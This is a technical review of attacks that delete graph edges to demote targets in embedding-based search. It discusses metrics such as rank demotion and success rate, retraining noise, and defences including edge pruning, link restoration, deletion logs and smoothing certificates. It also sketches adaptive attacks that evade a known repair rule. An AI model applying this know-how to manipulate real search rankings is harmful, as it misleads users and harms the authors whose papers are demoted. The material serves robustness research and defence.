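With encoders trained by EPAGCL, the ego-network scorer's five deletions lower targets by an average of 77 places on PubMed and 15 on Amazon-Photo. Part of this gap comes from graph size rather than the attack, so it doesn't mean that PubMed is five times as fragile. PubMed has 2.6 times as many nodes, which gives each target more competitors that can overtake it.

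### Counting the rivals a target falls past

Suppose a deletion lowers the target's similarity to the query from $s$ to $s'$ and leaves every rival's score unchanged. The target then loses one place for each rival that scores between the two values. If there are $N$ rivals and $F(x)$ is the share of them that score at most $x$, then

$$\Delta r=N\,\bigl[F(s)-F(s')\bigr]\approx N\,f(s)\,(s-s').$$

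The first expression is exact, and the second approximates it for small falls in score. Here $f(s)$ is the density of rivals' scores near $s$, or how crowded that part of the ranking is. In the three-neighbour example, deleting $a$ drops the target below two of its six rivals, so the share is one third and the demotion is two places.

Only the fall in similarity comes from the attack. To see how much the other two factors matter, suppose that the rivals' similarities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.15 on both Cora and PubMed, and that an attack lowers the target's similarity by 0.05. The table shows how many places the target loses.

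| Fall in similarity | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.20 to 0.15 | 353 | 2,574 |
| From 0.60 to 0.55 | 16 | 118 |

The same drop in a node's score lowers its rank by seven times as many places on PubMed as on Cora, because PubMed has seven times as many competing nodes. It lowers the rank by 22 times as many places in the middle of the ranking as near the top. The choice of targets can therefore affect the measured loss of rank more than the choice of graph. Neither of the two 2026 manuscripts reports where its targets ranked before the attack.

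The encoder affects crowding too. If it compressed the same rivals' scores into half the range, with a standard deviation of 0.075, a node whose score fell from 0.20 to 0.15 would drop nearly twice as many places. A fall of 0.05 is therefore not equivalent across encoders. The share of rivals that overtake the node is easier to compare, because it depends only on rank order.

The formula fails where rivals' scores change too, as they do for all rivals after retraining.

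### Dividing by the number of nodes

If every node is a candidate, dividing ARD by the number of nodes gives the average share of the list by which a target falls. The table shows this share for the results that Hosseini and colleagues report for their scorer with EPAGCL at $B=5$, and compares the budget with the average number of links per node.

| Graph | ARD | ARD as a share of nodes | Links per node | Share of those links in five deletions |
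|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 76.83 | 0.39% | 4.5 | all |
| Amazon-Photo | 15.34 | 0.20% | 31.1 | 16% |
| CoraFull | 17.02 | 0.09% | 6.4 | 78% |

Measured in rank places lost, the attack does slightly more damage on CoraFull than on Amazon-Photo, but measured as a share of the list, it does less than half as much. Switching from places to shares also reverses the order of the two graphs with GCA, where the shares are 0.14% for CoraFull and 0.17% for Amazon-Photo.

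Size can't explain the gap between PubMed and CoraFull, though. They differ by only 76 nodes, yet ARD is 4.5 times as high on PubMed. Random deletion with EPAGCL gives almost the same ratio (13.69 places on PubMed against 3.06 on CoraFull), which suggests that the gap comes from the graphs, targets or queries rather than the scorer. With GCA, however, random deletion promotes targets on PubMed and demotes them on CoraFull, so a single multiplier for each graph can't account for all the results.

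One plausible cause is crowding, where many competitors have similarity scores close to the target's. PubMed's papers fall into three subject classes and CoraFull's into 70. If the classes were equal in size, a PubMed paper would share its class with about 6,600 others and a CoraFull paper with about 280, so a small fall in similarity could drop the PubMed paper below many more close competitors. Hosseini and colleagues could test this with their trial deletions by measuring the crowding around each target as the share of competitors that overtake it divided by its fall in similarity.

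### Five deletions from four links or from 31

Deleting one link removes 22% of an average node's links on PubMed and 16% on CoraFull. It is therefore fairer to compare five deletions on Amazon-Photo with one deletion on either of those graphs.

| Graph and budget | Share of average links | Normalised ARD, EPAGCL | Normalised ARD, GCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, $B=1$ | 22% | 0.12% | 0.19% |
| Amazon-Photo, $B=5$ | 16% | 0.20% | 0.17% |
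| CoraFull, $B=1$ | 16% | 0.03% | 0.06% |

Amazon-Photo now looks the most fragile of the three datasets with EPAGCL, while PubMed still looks the most fragile with GCA, by a small margin. CoraFull looks the least fragile with both encoders, so its lower scores don't depend on how one counts the budget.

This comparison is rough because the average link counts cover the whole graph, not just the targets. A few nodes with hundreds of links can raise the average well above what most nodes have. If the PubMed targets had 20 links each, five deletions per target would remove only a quarter of each target's links.

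### When success rate and average demotion disagree

In *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval*, the edge impact estimator has a higher success rate on CiteSeer but a higher ARD on Cora. With a GCN, it succeeds on 81% of CiteSeer targets and 60% of Cora targets. Its ARD at five deletions is about 4 on CiteSeer and about 5 on Cora, judging by the plot's axes. Dividing ARD by the number of nodes widens that gap slightly because CiteSeer is the larger graph.

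Both results can be true if the attack demotes more targets on CiteSeer but by fewer places on average. If the success rates also refer to five deletions, dividing ARD by ASR gives an average fall of at least five places among the demoted targets on CiteSeer and at least eight on Cora. With GraphSAGE, the two metrics agree, since CiteSeer has the higher success rate and its ARD also reaches slightly higher.

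ASR depends on the number of candidates differently from ARD. When any drop counts as a success, the target only has to fall past one rival. If rivals' scores are scattered independently and the target falls past an average of $\lambda$ of them, the chance that it passes at least one is about $1-e^{-\lambda}$. An attack that always lowers the target's similarity just enough to cross 0.03% of the rivals' distribution would succeed 56% of the time on Cora, 63% on CiteSeer and nearly 100% on PubMed, even if the embeddings moved equally far on all three.

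Beyond that point, extra candidates barely raise the success rate but still raise ARD. When an attack fails on a large graph such as PubMed, the target's similarity has probably increased. On Cora, it may have dropped, but not far enough to reach the next rival's.

If the threshold is a fixed number of places, scores still depend on graph size even when the threshold is stricter. A fall of ten places is 0.37% of Cora's list and 0.05% of PubMed's. To require the same relative fall on both graphs, the threshold would have to be a percentage of the candidates.

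### Does success grow with size and density?

Khosrojerdi and colleagues write that success rates rise with graph size and suggest that structural rules work better on denser, highly connected graphs. Their three graphs have the following properties.

| Graph | Nodes | Links per node | Share of possible links present | Subject classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 3.9 | 0.14% | 7 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 2.7 | 0.08% | 6 |
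| PubMed | 19,717 | 4.5 | 0.02% | 3 |

Under both encoders, the success rates of the degree rule, the PageRank rule and VIKING rise with the number of nodes. The estimator is an exception, since under both encoders it does slightly better on CiteSeer than on PubMed, which has more nodes.

Graph density doesn't account for the differences in scores under either common definition. By links per node, CiteSeer is sparser than Cora, yet every method succeeds more often on CiteSeer. By the share of possible links that exist, PubMed is by far the sparsest of the three. Anyone claiming that denser graphs are easier to attack would have to explain both cases.

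Even the pattern with size is weak evidence, because a property unrelated to vulnerability has a one in six chance of ranking three graphs in the same order as their attack success rates. The baselines' success also rises as the number of subject classes falls, so class count fits their results as well as size does.

A benchmark of attacks on node classification gives some reason to think that PubMed's high scores come from its number of candidates. Ngo and colleagues found that, with five changes, misclassification rates on ordinary encoders reached 70% on Cora and CiteSeer but were lowest on PubMed, the graph that looks most fragile when measured by rank. A misclassification rate doesn't grow when a graph has more competing nodes. This evidence is only suggestive, because their attacks could add edges and aimed to get nodes misclassified rather than demoted.

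Separating the causes would require changing one property at a time. The simplest test is to keep the graph, encoder, targets and deletions fixed and rank each target among random subsets of the candidates, varying the subset size. If ARD grows in proportion to subset size, the number of candidates fully explains that growth.

Deletion experiments on artificial graphs can separate the effect of size from that of connectivity, but they should keep the average degree constant as the graph grows. In *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026) instead kept 1% of all possible links while varying the size from 200 to 12,800 nodes. The average node therefore has about two links in the smallest graph and 128 in the largest. That design suits their question about embeddings, but in a deletion experiment a budget of five links would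 exceed the average node's whole neighbourhood in the smallest graph and cover only 4% of it in the largest.

### One graph under two encoders

On PubMed, deleting five random links demotes targets by 13.69 places with EPAGCL but promotes them by 14.39 with GCA, so a typical link seems to raise a paper's rank with EPAGCL and lower it with GCA.

The encoder also changes the measured damage from well-chosen deletions, by an amount that depends on the graph. After one deletion, the ego-network scorer's ARD with GCA is 1.6 times its ARD with EPAGCL on PubMed and 1.9 times on CoraFull, but 0.9 times on Amazon-Photo. A test on CoraFull alone would suggest that GCA makes a search system much easier to attack than EPAGCL does, although the ARD on Amazon-Photo is slightly lower with GCA.

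The reversal under random deletion may occur because the two training methods produce embeddings that use neighbours differently. It may also occur because the queries changed, since a query that is itself a node gets a different vector from each encoder. Hosseini and colleagues don't give enough detail to choose between these explanations.

Chance is a third possible explanation. The effect of random deletion grows fairly steadily with the budget under both encoders, though in opposite directions, so an unlucky choice of links is less likely. An unusual training run is still possible, because if all five budgets share one trained encoder, any quirk of that encoder would shift all five results together.

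### How much ranks move without an attack

Several studies have measured how much embeddings change when researchers retrain the same method on the same graph. Schumacher, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, trained 30 embeddings per graph with each of five methods and compared every node's 20 nearest neighbours between runs. Those neighbours are the first 20 results in a search that starts from the node, so the comparison shows how much these results would change after retraining on an unchanged graph.

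They used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on either. It is 1 for identical lists and 0.33 when two lists of 20 share ten neighbours. For GraphSAGE it was close to 0, so two training runs gave almost completely different lists. For LINE, node2vec (a method based on random walks) and SDNE (a neural network that learns to reconstruct the links), between 20% and 80% of the neighbours matched, depending largely on the graph. HOPE, which factorises a matrix of Katz similarities and uses almost no randomness, gave nearly the same lists every time.

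Crowding helps to explain the middle group (LINE, node2vec and SDNE). A node's cosine similarities to its closest neighbours stayed almost the same from run to run, although the neighbour lists changed. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that similar nodes form clusters, in which small changes in angle are enough to change which nodes are nearest. A search system with clusters like these would reorder its results after very small shifts, whether from an attack or from retraining.

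The 2020 result for GraphSAGE may be partly due to the implementation. The 2026 study by Schumacher and colleagues used different code and covered more than 150,000 embeddings with 4 to 4,096 dimensions. GraphSAGE's neighbour overlap rose to a comparatively low peak at intermediate dimensions, then fell. Deep Graph Infomax, which resembles the encoders in the ranking studies more closely because it trains a GCN without labels, had low to moderate overlap. Near-perfect overlap was rare for all methods.

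The dimensions that gave the most stable embeddings often didn't give the best predictions, so a researcher who tunes an encoder for accuracy can't assume that its rankings will be stable too. Neither ranking manuscript reports its embedding dimension.

Which encoder looks more stable also depends on the measure. In *Geometric Instability of Graph Neural Networks on Large Graphs*, Morris, Shen and colleagues (2023) centred and normalised each run's embeddings, averaged the similarity of all linked pairs, and took the standard deviation of that average over 30 seeds. On Cora, that standard deviation was 3.0% for GraphSAGE and 4.0% for a GCN, and both values were less than half as large on a much larger citation graph. An average over thousands of links can stay steady while individual nodes' embeddings change a lot, so this index probably understates the noise in one target's rank.

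Models with similar classification accuracy can still classify individual nodes differently. Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, trained 50 models per graph that differed only in their starting weights and in small variations from the graphics card. The accuracy of the graph convolutional networks had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on both CiteSeer and PubMed, but two models disagreed on the class of 7.3% of CiteSeer papers and 2.6% of PubMed papers on average. Ranks should change more often than classes, since a small change in score can move a paper past the next one in the ranking without moving it across a class boundary.

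Some researchers found that predictions for central nodes were more stable, but a 2020 study found no consistent relation between a node's centrality and the stability of its embedding. Researchers should therefore measure retraining noise for the nodes they attack instead of using a figure for the whole graph.

Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same scores, because parallel operations on a graphics card can finish in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *Distilling Influences to Mitigate Prediction Churn in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) notes that predictions can then differ even if the starting weights are the same. Testing with a single seed also measures only one of the encoders that the training method could have produced.

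The density formula suggests a useful way to compare demotion with this noise. Suppose retraining shifts the target's similarity relative to its rivals by a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Its rank then varies by about $Nf(s)\sigma$ places, and the ratio of demotion to noise is

$$\frac{N f(s)\,(s-s')}{N f(s)\,\sigma}=\frac{s-s'}{\sigma}.$$

The ratio of an attack's demotion to the rank change caused by retraining does not depend on the number of rivals or how crowded their scores are, at least for small changes. If an attack lowers the similarity by 0.02 and retraining shifts it by 0.04, the ratio is 0.5 on both Cora and PubMed, although the number of places lost may be many times larger on one than on the other. This ratio matters to an attacker who expects the system to retrain soon, because a demotion much smaller than the retraining noise could disappear at the next update.

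Neither ranking manuscript reports confidence intervals, random seeds or a run without deletions. The retraining studies don't measure EPAGCL or GCA, so they don't show how much the manuscripts' scores vary by chance either.

### Attacks compared under equal conditions

In a May 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues showed how much the ranking of attacks can change when all of them face the same conditions. They used the same data splits and targets for every attack and tuned the encoders under attack and the attackers' stand-in models in the same way.

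No attack was best everywhere. On the three citation graphs, where linked papers usually share a class, Nettack had an average place of 1.64 among the seven attacks. On two graphs of Wikipedia pages, where linked pages often belong to different classes, it averaged 5.48. The deliberately naive attack did better on the Wikipedia graphs, averaging 2.33 compared with 6.27 on the citation graphs. Testing only on citation graphs would have made it look useless.

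The budget also affected which graphs looked more vulnerable. With a budget of one change, attacks on ordinary encoders caused an average of 34% of targets to be misclassified on the Wikipedia graphs and 28% on the citation graphs. With five changes, the rate was higher on the citation graphs, at 52% compared with 47% on the Wikipedia graphs.

Two choices that papers often leave out had large effects:

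- **The targets' degrees.** The average misclassification rate for the highest-degree targets was between 5% and 28%, with no defence in place. Nodes with few links were much easier to attack. Earlier evaluations mostly chose targets by the classifier's confidence and by chance, which can leave out well-connected nodes.
- **The tuning of the encoder.** For one combination of attack and encoder, replacing a fixed configuration with a tuned one changed the misclassification rate by an average of 15 points. Tuned encoders were generally easier to attack on Cora and CiteSeer but sometimes harder on PubMed.

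GraphSAGE was the most resistant of the four ordinary encoders on the citation graphs. The ECIR results don't show a similar advantage in ranking, since the estimator succeeds less often against GraphSAGE than against a GCN on Cora but slightly more often on CiteSeer and PubMed.

Scores also varied between runs. With one change on Cora, the six attacks other than the naive one made a fixed GCN misclassify between 26% and 32% of targets. The standard deviation between runs was probably about four percentage points, assuming the printed values of 0.04 are fractions, so a single run of each attack could easily have ranked them differently. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that the method of setting an encoder's starting weights can also affect robustness, but the benchmark used only each encoder's usual method and so didn't test this.

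### A protocol for comparable scores

A ranking study could make its scores comparable by taking the following steps.

1. **Describe the competition.** Report the number of candidates, how the study counts links, the embedding dimension, and the distributions of the targets' degrees and starting ranks.
2. **Match the targets.** Compare targets with the same number of links on every graph, for example 50 with two links, 50 with five and 50 with 20, and report each group separately. Within each group, choose targets from similar positions in the results. The largest group should have more links than the budget.
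3. **Train several encoders on the intact graph.** Five seeds give ten pairs of runs, which show how far each target moves without any deletion. Use separate runs to choose the targets and to measure the noise.
4. **Test evasion and poisoning separately.** For evasion, repeat the attack on each of the five fixed encoders. For poisoning, retrain with several seeds after the deletions and subtract the average change in the runs without deletions. With 100 targets, five budgets and five seeds, this takes 2,500 training runs for each method on each graph, so a smaller sample of targets may be necessary.
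5. **Report several scores for the same deletions.** These should include ARD in places, ARD divided by the number of rivals, the average fall in similarity, and the share of targets that leave the top ten. A success rate should have a stated threshold and a matching rate for random deletion. For poisoning, also divide each target's demotion by its retraining noise.
6. **Give intervals that include the encoder.** A thousand targets tested on one encoder can't show how much the result depends on that encoder. Resample the training runs first and then the targets within them, and recompute the difference between two methods each time. The 2026 study of embedding stability used 10,000 such resamples of its training runs and excluded comparisons of a run with itself, which would have made the embeddings look more stable than they were.

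## Protecting a ranking against deleted edges

Many defences for graph neural networks are designed for attacks that add edges. They remove links between unlike nodes, which can't restore a link that an attacker has deleted. Other measures are better suited to deleted edges, but none of the defence papers discussed here reports a test against an attack that demotes a node in a ranking. Hosseini and colleagues mention countermeasures on their lab's website but don't describe any.

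*EdgePruner* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence for contrastive encoders such as GCA. The defence uses gradients to estimate how removing each link would change the contrastive loss. It deletes the link with the largest estimated reduction, considering only links whose ends have dissimilar features, and then retrains the encoder for one epoch. It repeats these steps for up to 10% of the links and keeps the version of the graph with the lowest loss.

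EdgePruner, a defense that removes edges, was tested against CLGA, a poisoning attack that adds or deletes the edges that most increase the contrastive loss. With a budget of 10% of Cora's edges, CLGA added 528 edges and deleted none. Against this attack, EdgePruner raised classification accuracy on Coauthor-CS, a network of co-authors, from 81.3% to 90.9%. After a deletion-only attack, there are no added edges to find, so EdgePruner could only remove more of the original ones.

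Dissimilar features are also an unreliable sign of an attack. In the attacked Cora graph, the average cosine similarity was 0.167 for original links and 0.029 for added ones, but similarities for the original links had a standard deviation of 0.127, so many of those links probably connect papers that look as unrelated as those joined by added links. A filter that removes such a link can demote a paper even when there is no attack. Suppose a computing paper with features $(1,4)$ has links to a biology paper $(4,0)$ and a computing paper $(0,3)$. With the additive encoder, its similarity to the biology query $(1,0)$ is 0.58. Removing the biology link lowers it to 0.14.

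Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested a simpler filter, which removes links between papers whose language-model embeddings are dissimilar. One of their attacks, DICE, deletes links within classes and adds links between classes. On PubMed, the filter raised a GCN's accuracy under DICE from 85.7% to 94.2%, slightly above its accuracy before the attack. On Cora, it recovered less than one of the 11 percentage points lost. The PubMed result shows that a classifier can recover without the deleted links being restored, but not that papers within a class return to their original ranking.

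### Adding links back

An operator could instead predict which links are missing and add them. In *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) present LLM4RGNN, which both adds and removes links. They had GPT-4 rate how relevant pairs of papers were to each other, using only their text, and trained a smaller language model on about 26,500 of these ratings. The smaller model rates every link in the attacked graph, and the method removes those with low ratings. A small network trained on the smaller model's ratings then predicts links from the two papers' text embeddings, and the method adds the most likely missing links to each node.

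Most of the measured benefit came from removing suspicious links. Mettack, the gradient attack also known as MetaAttack, lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 57.4% by changing 20% of the links. Removing suspicious links raised accuracy to 78.7%, and adding predicted links then raised it to 81.4%. Removal would be expected to help more here because Mettack mostly adds links. When DICE changed 40% of Cora's links, the full method raised accuracy from 71.6% to 79.5%. Zhang and colleagues report the separate effects of removal and addition only for Mettack, so the DICE result doesn't show how much the added links contributed.

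LLM4RGNN also isn't designed to recover the specific links an attacker deleted. After the 20% Mettack attack, it added 9,878 links to Cora, almost twice as many as the original graph contains. Extra links between papers on the same subject may help a classifier. In a search system, adding this many would change the embeddings of most papers to repair the loss of five links or fewer.

A text-based predictor may also add the wrong links for a given query. In the three-neighbour example, the target has features $(1,1)$, and deleting its link to $a=(4,0)$ drops it from fourth to sixth. A predictor that links nodes with similar text would connect the target to other nodes with features $(1,1)$. Three such links raise its similarity from 0.45 to 0.58 but leave it in sixth place. Restoring the link to $a$ would return it to fourth.

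The computation is manageable for graphs of this size. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model once for all graphs, which took up to nine hours, and applying the method took up to 90 minutes per experiment. The link predictor checks every pair of nodes, so the computation grows with the square of the number of nodes. For a graph of 169,343 papers, Zhang and colleagues checked only each paper's 2,000 most similar papers, and applying the method took about seven hours.

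### Encoders that expect missing links

Another approach is to leave the graph as it is and use an encoder that copes with gaps. Hamidi Rad, Bagheri and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Neural Model for Searching over Incomplete Graphs*, designed one for keyword search, and it comes closer to retrieval than the other defences here. It describes each node in four ways:

- its position in the whole graph, relative to a set of anchor nodes
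- the pattern of links immediately around it, from the Weisfeiler-Lehman algorithm, which repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels
- its surroundings a few steps further out
- its keywords, which the model compresses into a short vector.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, combines the four into one embedding. If some of a node's links are missing, the keywords and its wider position in the graph may still identify it. Hamidi Rad and colleagues report that the model outperformed earlier methods and was particularly robust to missing values.

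Edges can be missing from a graph because of technical errors, privacy rules, outdated records and similar causes. An attacker chooses which edges to delete, which makes the ranking harder to protect. Deleting one of a node's edges usually changes the node's Weisfeiler-Lehman label, and deleting a bridge can change the node's distance to every anchor on the other side.

Their task also differs from ranking single papers, because the system returns a group of connected nodes that together cover the keywords. A common score for this task adds up the distances from node $v$ to the nearest node containing each keyword:

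$$\mathrm{score}(v,q)=\sum_j \mathrm{dist}_{\min}(v,w_j).$$

Lower scores are better. Deletions can lengthen these distances but never shorten them, so losing a link can't improve a node's score, as it can with embedding similarity. A node that itself contains all the keywords scores zero however many links it loses.

Training can also prepare an encoder for missing links. *Edge Self-Adversarial Augmentation Enhances Graph Contrastive Learning Against Neighborhood Inconsistency* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a method called EDA-GCL, which trains a second network to choose the weights of the links in two views of the graph, rather than deleting links at random. Each stored link has a nonzero weight in only one view, so the encoder must produce similar embeddings for a node from two different sets of incoming messages.

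The second network tries to maximise

$$\sum_{(i,k)}\bigl\lVert[z_i;z_k]-[z_k;z_i]\bigr\rVert^2=2\sum_{(i,k)}\lVert z_i-z_k\rVert^2,$$

where the sum runs over linked nodes and $[z_i;z_k]$ places one embedding after the other. The right-hand side shows that this amounts to pushing linked nodes apart. A penalty on the difference between the weights in the two directions keeps the changes moderate.

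EDA-GCL should help a node withstand the loss of some of its neighbours, but it trains against a different adversary from the one in a ranking attack. It is designed to reduce the influence of neighbours that disagree with the node, whereas a rank attacker removes links to neighbours that support the node's match with a query, and these may agree with the node completely. The paper reports gains on several graph tasks and under several kinds of noise. The adversarial step requires less computation than running a gradient attack at every training step, because its computation grows with the number of links, but the contrastive loss still compares every node with all the others.

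### Relying more on the text

Deleting a link doesn't change a paper's text, so an attacker can do less damage to an encoder that gives the text more weight. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing simple word features with embeddings from language models. They combined eight ways of producing the embeddings with three encoders and ran six attacks on the links. The table gives the relative loss of accuracy when Nettack made five changes to each target and the encoder was trained on the altered graph. TAPE, one of the two most robust of the eight, embeds a language model's explanations of each paper along with the original text.

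| Features and encoder | Cora | PubMed | Amazon products | Recent arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features, GCN | 32.0% | 20.7% | 11.3% | 17.7% |
| TAPE, GCN | 21.3% | 6.2% | 3.4% | 12.5% |
| Simple features, GraphSAGE | 20.2% | 7.0% | 13.3% | 12.1% |
| TAPE, GraphSAGE | 11.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 4.1% |

On the three citation graphs, switching from a GCN to GraphSAGE reduced the loss about as much as adding TAPE. Ma and colleagues suggest that GraphSAGE benefits from keeping a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' vectors. An operator might therefore get much of the protection without a language model, though not on the product graph.

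Not every language model helped. Ma and colleagues used LLaMA-2 without fine-tuning, and under Mettack on PubMed, a GCN with its embeddings lost 16.9% of its accuracy, compared with 14.0% for a GCN with simple features. They attribute the strong results of some other models to fine-tuning on each dataset. A search system without subject labels might not be able to fine-tune its model this way.

The size of the effect also depends on the experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that Mettack at a 20% rate reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora and PubMed by an average of 35.5% with simple features and 23.1% with language-model features. Ma and colleagues measured losses of 7.9% on Cora and 14.0% on PubMed for the same attack at the same rate. The Nettack test targeted only nodes with more than ten links, so its results are also weak evidence about the average paper in a citation graph, which five deletions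 could isolate.

For a ranking, the operator can limit the damage directly by mixing two similarities:

$$s=(1-\beta)\cos(z_t,q)+\beta\cos(x_t,q).$$

Here $x_t$ contains the target's own features, and each cosine uses a query vector in the matching space. Deletions can't change the second term. In the protein example, cutting the two biology links lowers the embedding similarity from 0.83 to 0.51, while the text similarity stays at 0.71. With $\beta=0.5$, the combined score falls from 0.77 to 0.61, which is half the drop in embedding similarity. The number of places lost may not halve, because mixing also changes the scores of competing papers. Mixing also weakens the graph's contribution, including for papers whose links are the best evidence of what they are about.

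### Keeping a record of deletions

An operator who has kept a record of deleted links can restore them without having to predict them. A log can record when each link disappeared and which account or program removed it. The operator can also rank the papers with the same encoder on the current graph and on an earlier copy. If a paper has dropped sharply, restoring its lost links one at a time shows how much each affects its rank, although some deletions lower the rank only in combination.

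Logging deleted edges should work best on citation graphs. Published papers rarely lose references, so a missing citation link is suspicious even if the cited paper's rank hasn't changed, and the operator can check it against the citing paper's reference list. Members of a social network often remove connections, so the log would contain many harmless deletions.

Using the same encoder for both rankings matters because retraining also changes papers' ranks. If retraining noise has a standard deviation of 20 places, as assumed earlier, an alarm set at a drop of 47 places would falsely flag nearly 1,000 PubMed papers on a single query. If the changes follow a bell curve, limiting false alarms to an average of one per query requires a threshold of about 110 places, which is more than any average demotion that Hosseini and colleagues report.

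Storing the history takes little space, since only the links need one. Ranking many queries twice takes more computation, but with a fixed encoder the operator can limit the check to papers within a few steps of a deleted link. An attacker could spread the deletions over several months so that each causes only a small drop. Comparing the current graph with a copy from a year ago as well as one from yesterday makes that harder. An insider who can edit the log could hide the deletions, so a different person or system should control it.

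### Guarantees for a limited number of deletions

The defenses described so far may fail against an untried attack. A robustness certificate guarantees that no attack within stated limits can change a particular output. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, obtain one through randomized smoothing. They run the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the graph and take the majority vote as the answer, and the certificate applies to that answer.

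The attacker can add at most $r_a$ edges and delete at most $r_d$. The noise removes each existing edge from a copy of the graph with probability $p_-$ and adds each missing edge with probability $p_+$. Using a single rate for both would add too many random edges to a sparse graph. On a version of Cora with 2,810 papers, flipping every entry of the adjacency matrix with a probability of only 1% would add about 28 random edges per paper, when the average paper has six.

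For an attacker who only deletes, the mathematics becomes simple if the noise never adds links. Suppose the attacker deletes $r$ links. With probability $p_-^{\,r}$, the noise would have removed all of them anyway, and those copies look the same whether or not the attack took place. Let $p$ be the share of copies of the intact graph that give the majority answer. In the worst case, all the copies that disagree, a share of $1-p$, are among those that have lost the $r$ links. After the attack every copy has lost them, so the share that disagrees can rise to $(1-p)/p_-^{\,r}$. The majority answer is safe as long as this stays below one half:

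$$p>1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_-^{\,r}.$$

The table shows the agreement this requires.

| Deletions | $p_-=0.4$ | $p_-=0.6$ | $p_-=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 96.1% | 83.6% |

Stronger noise makes the condition easier to meet but leaves the classifier less of the graph to use. At $p_-=0.6$, an average Cora paper keeps fewer than two of its four links in each copy. The operator can only estimate $p$ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. For five deletions at that noise rate and 99% confidence, the operator needs at least 117 copies, even if all of them give the same result.

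The guarantee applies to evasion attacks and covers deletions anywhere in the graph, including links that don't touch the target. It covers only the predicted class, so a paper can keep its certified label of "biology" while falling from second to two-hundredth among biology papers.

The same method can give a guarantee about rank if the operator ranks all the candidates in each random copy and records whether the target is in the top ten. This is a yes-or-no classification, so the condition above applies. The guarantee also accounts for changes in the rivals' scores, because every copy has its own complete ranking. With five deletions and $p_-=0.6$, the target would have to be in the top ten in more than 96.1% of the copies. Many papers near the bottom of the first page would probably fail this test.

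Such a guarantee holds only if the search system uses the vote. Each copy has ten places, so the papers' vote shares add up to ten, and anywhere from none to 19 papers can have a majority. The operator would still need a rule for filling and ordering the page, and the certificate wouldn't cover that rule.

If an attacker can delete only the target's own links, an exact check is often easier. When the encoder is fixed and doesn't sample neighbours, the operator can try every possible set of deletions and record the target's worst rank for each query. This gives a guarantee for the ordinary ranking, without any noise, but it is practical only for targets with few links.

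### Attackers who know the defence

If an operator applies a repair procedure $R$ to the graph before ranking, the attacker should choose the deletions $D$ that do the most harm *after* the repair:

$$\max_{|D|\le B}\; r\bigl(t;\,R(G\setminus D),\,q\bigr).$$

A test that reuses deletions chosen for an undefended system can make a weak defence look perfect. Suppose the target has features $(2,1)$ and neighbours $(8,4)$, $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$, and the operator restores any missing link between papers whose features have a cosine of at least 0.95. With the additive encoder, the target's similarity to the query $(1,0)$ is 0.82. Deleting the link to $(8,4)$ does the most damage of any single deletion, lowering the similarity to 0.71, but the operator restores that link and the attack fails. An attacker who knows the rule deletes the link to $(3,0)$ instead, which lowers the similarity to 0.74. The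 operator doesn't restore this link because the two papers' features have a cosine of only 0.89.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with added links. They gave the attacker the fine-tuned language model, so that it could add only links that the model would rate highly enough to keep. When the attacker changed 10% of PubMed's links, an undefended GCN was 81.5% accurate, compared with 67.5% under ordinary Mettack, so having to avoid detection made the attack much weaker. LLM4RGNN raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.8%. Kato and colleagues also report that EdgePruner withstood an attacker who knew about it. Both defences were tested against attacks that mainly add links, and an attacker who only deletes links has no added links to disguise.

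Either of the 2026 ranking attacks could account for a repair procedure without a new design. The attacker would apply the repair after each trial deletion, measure the target's rank or similarity, and train the edge-scoring model on those results.
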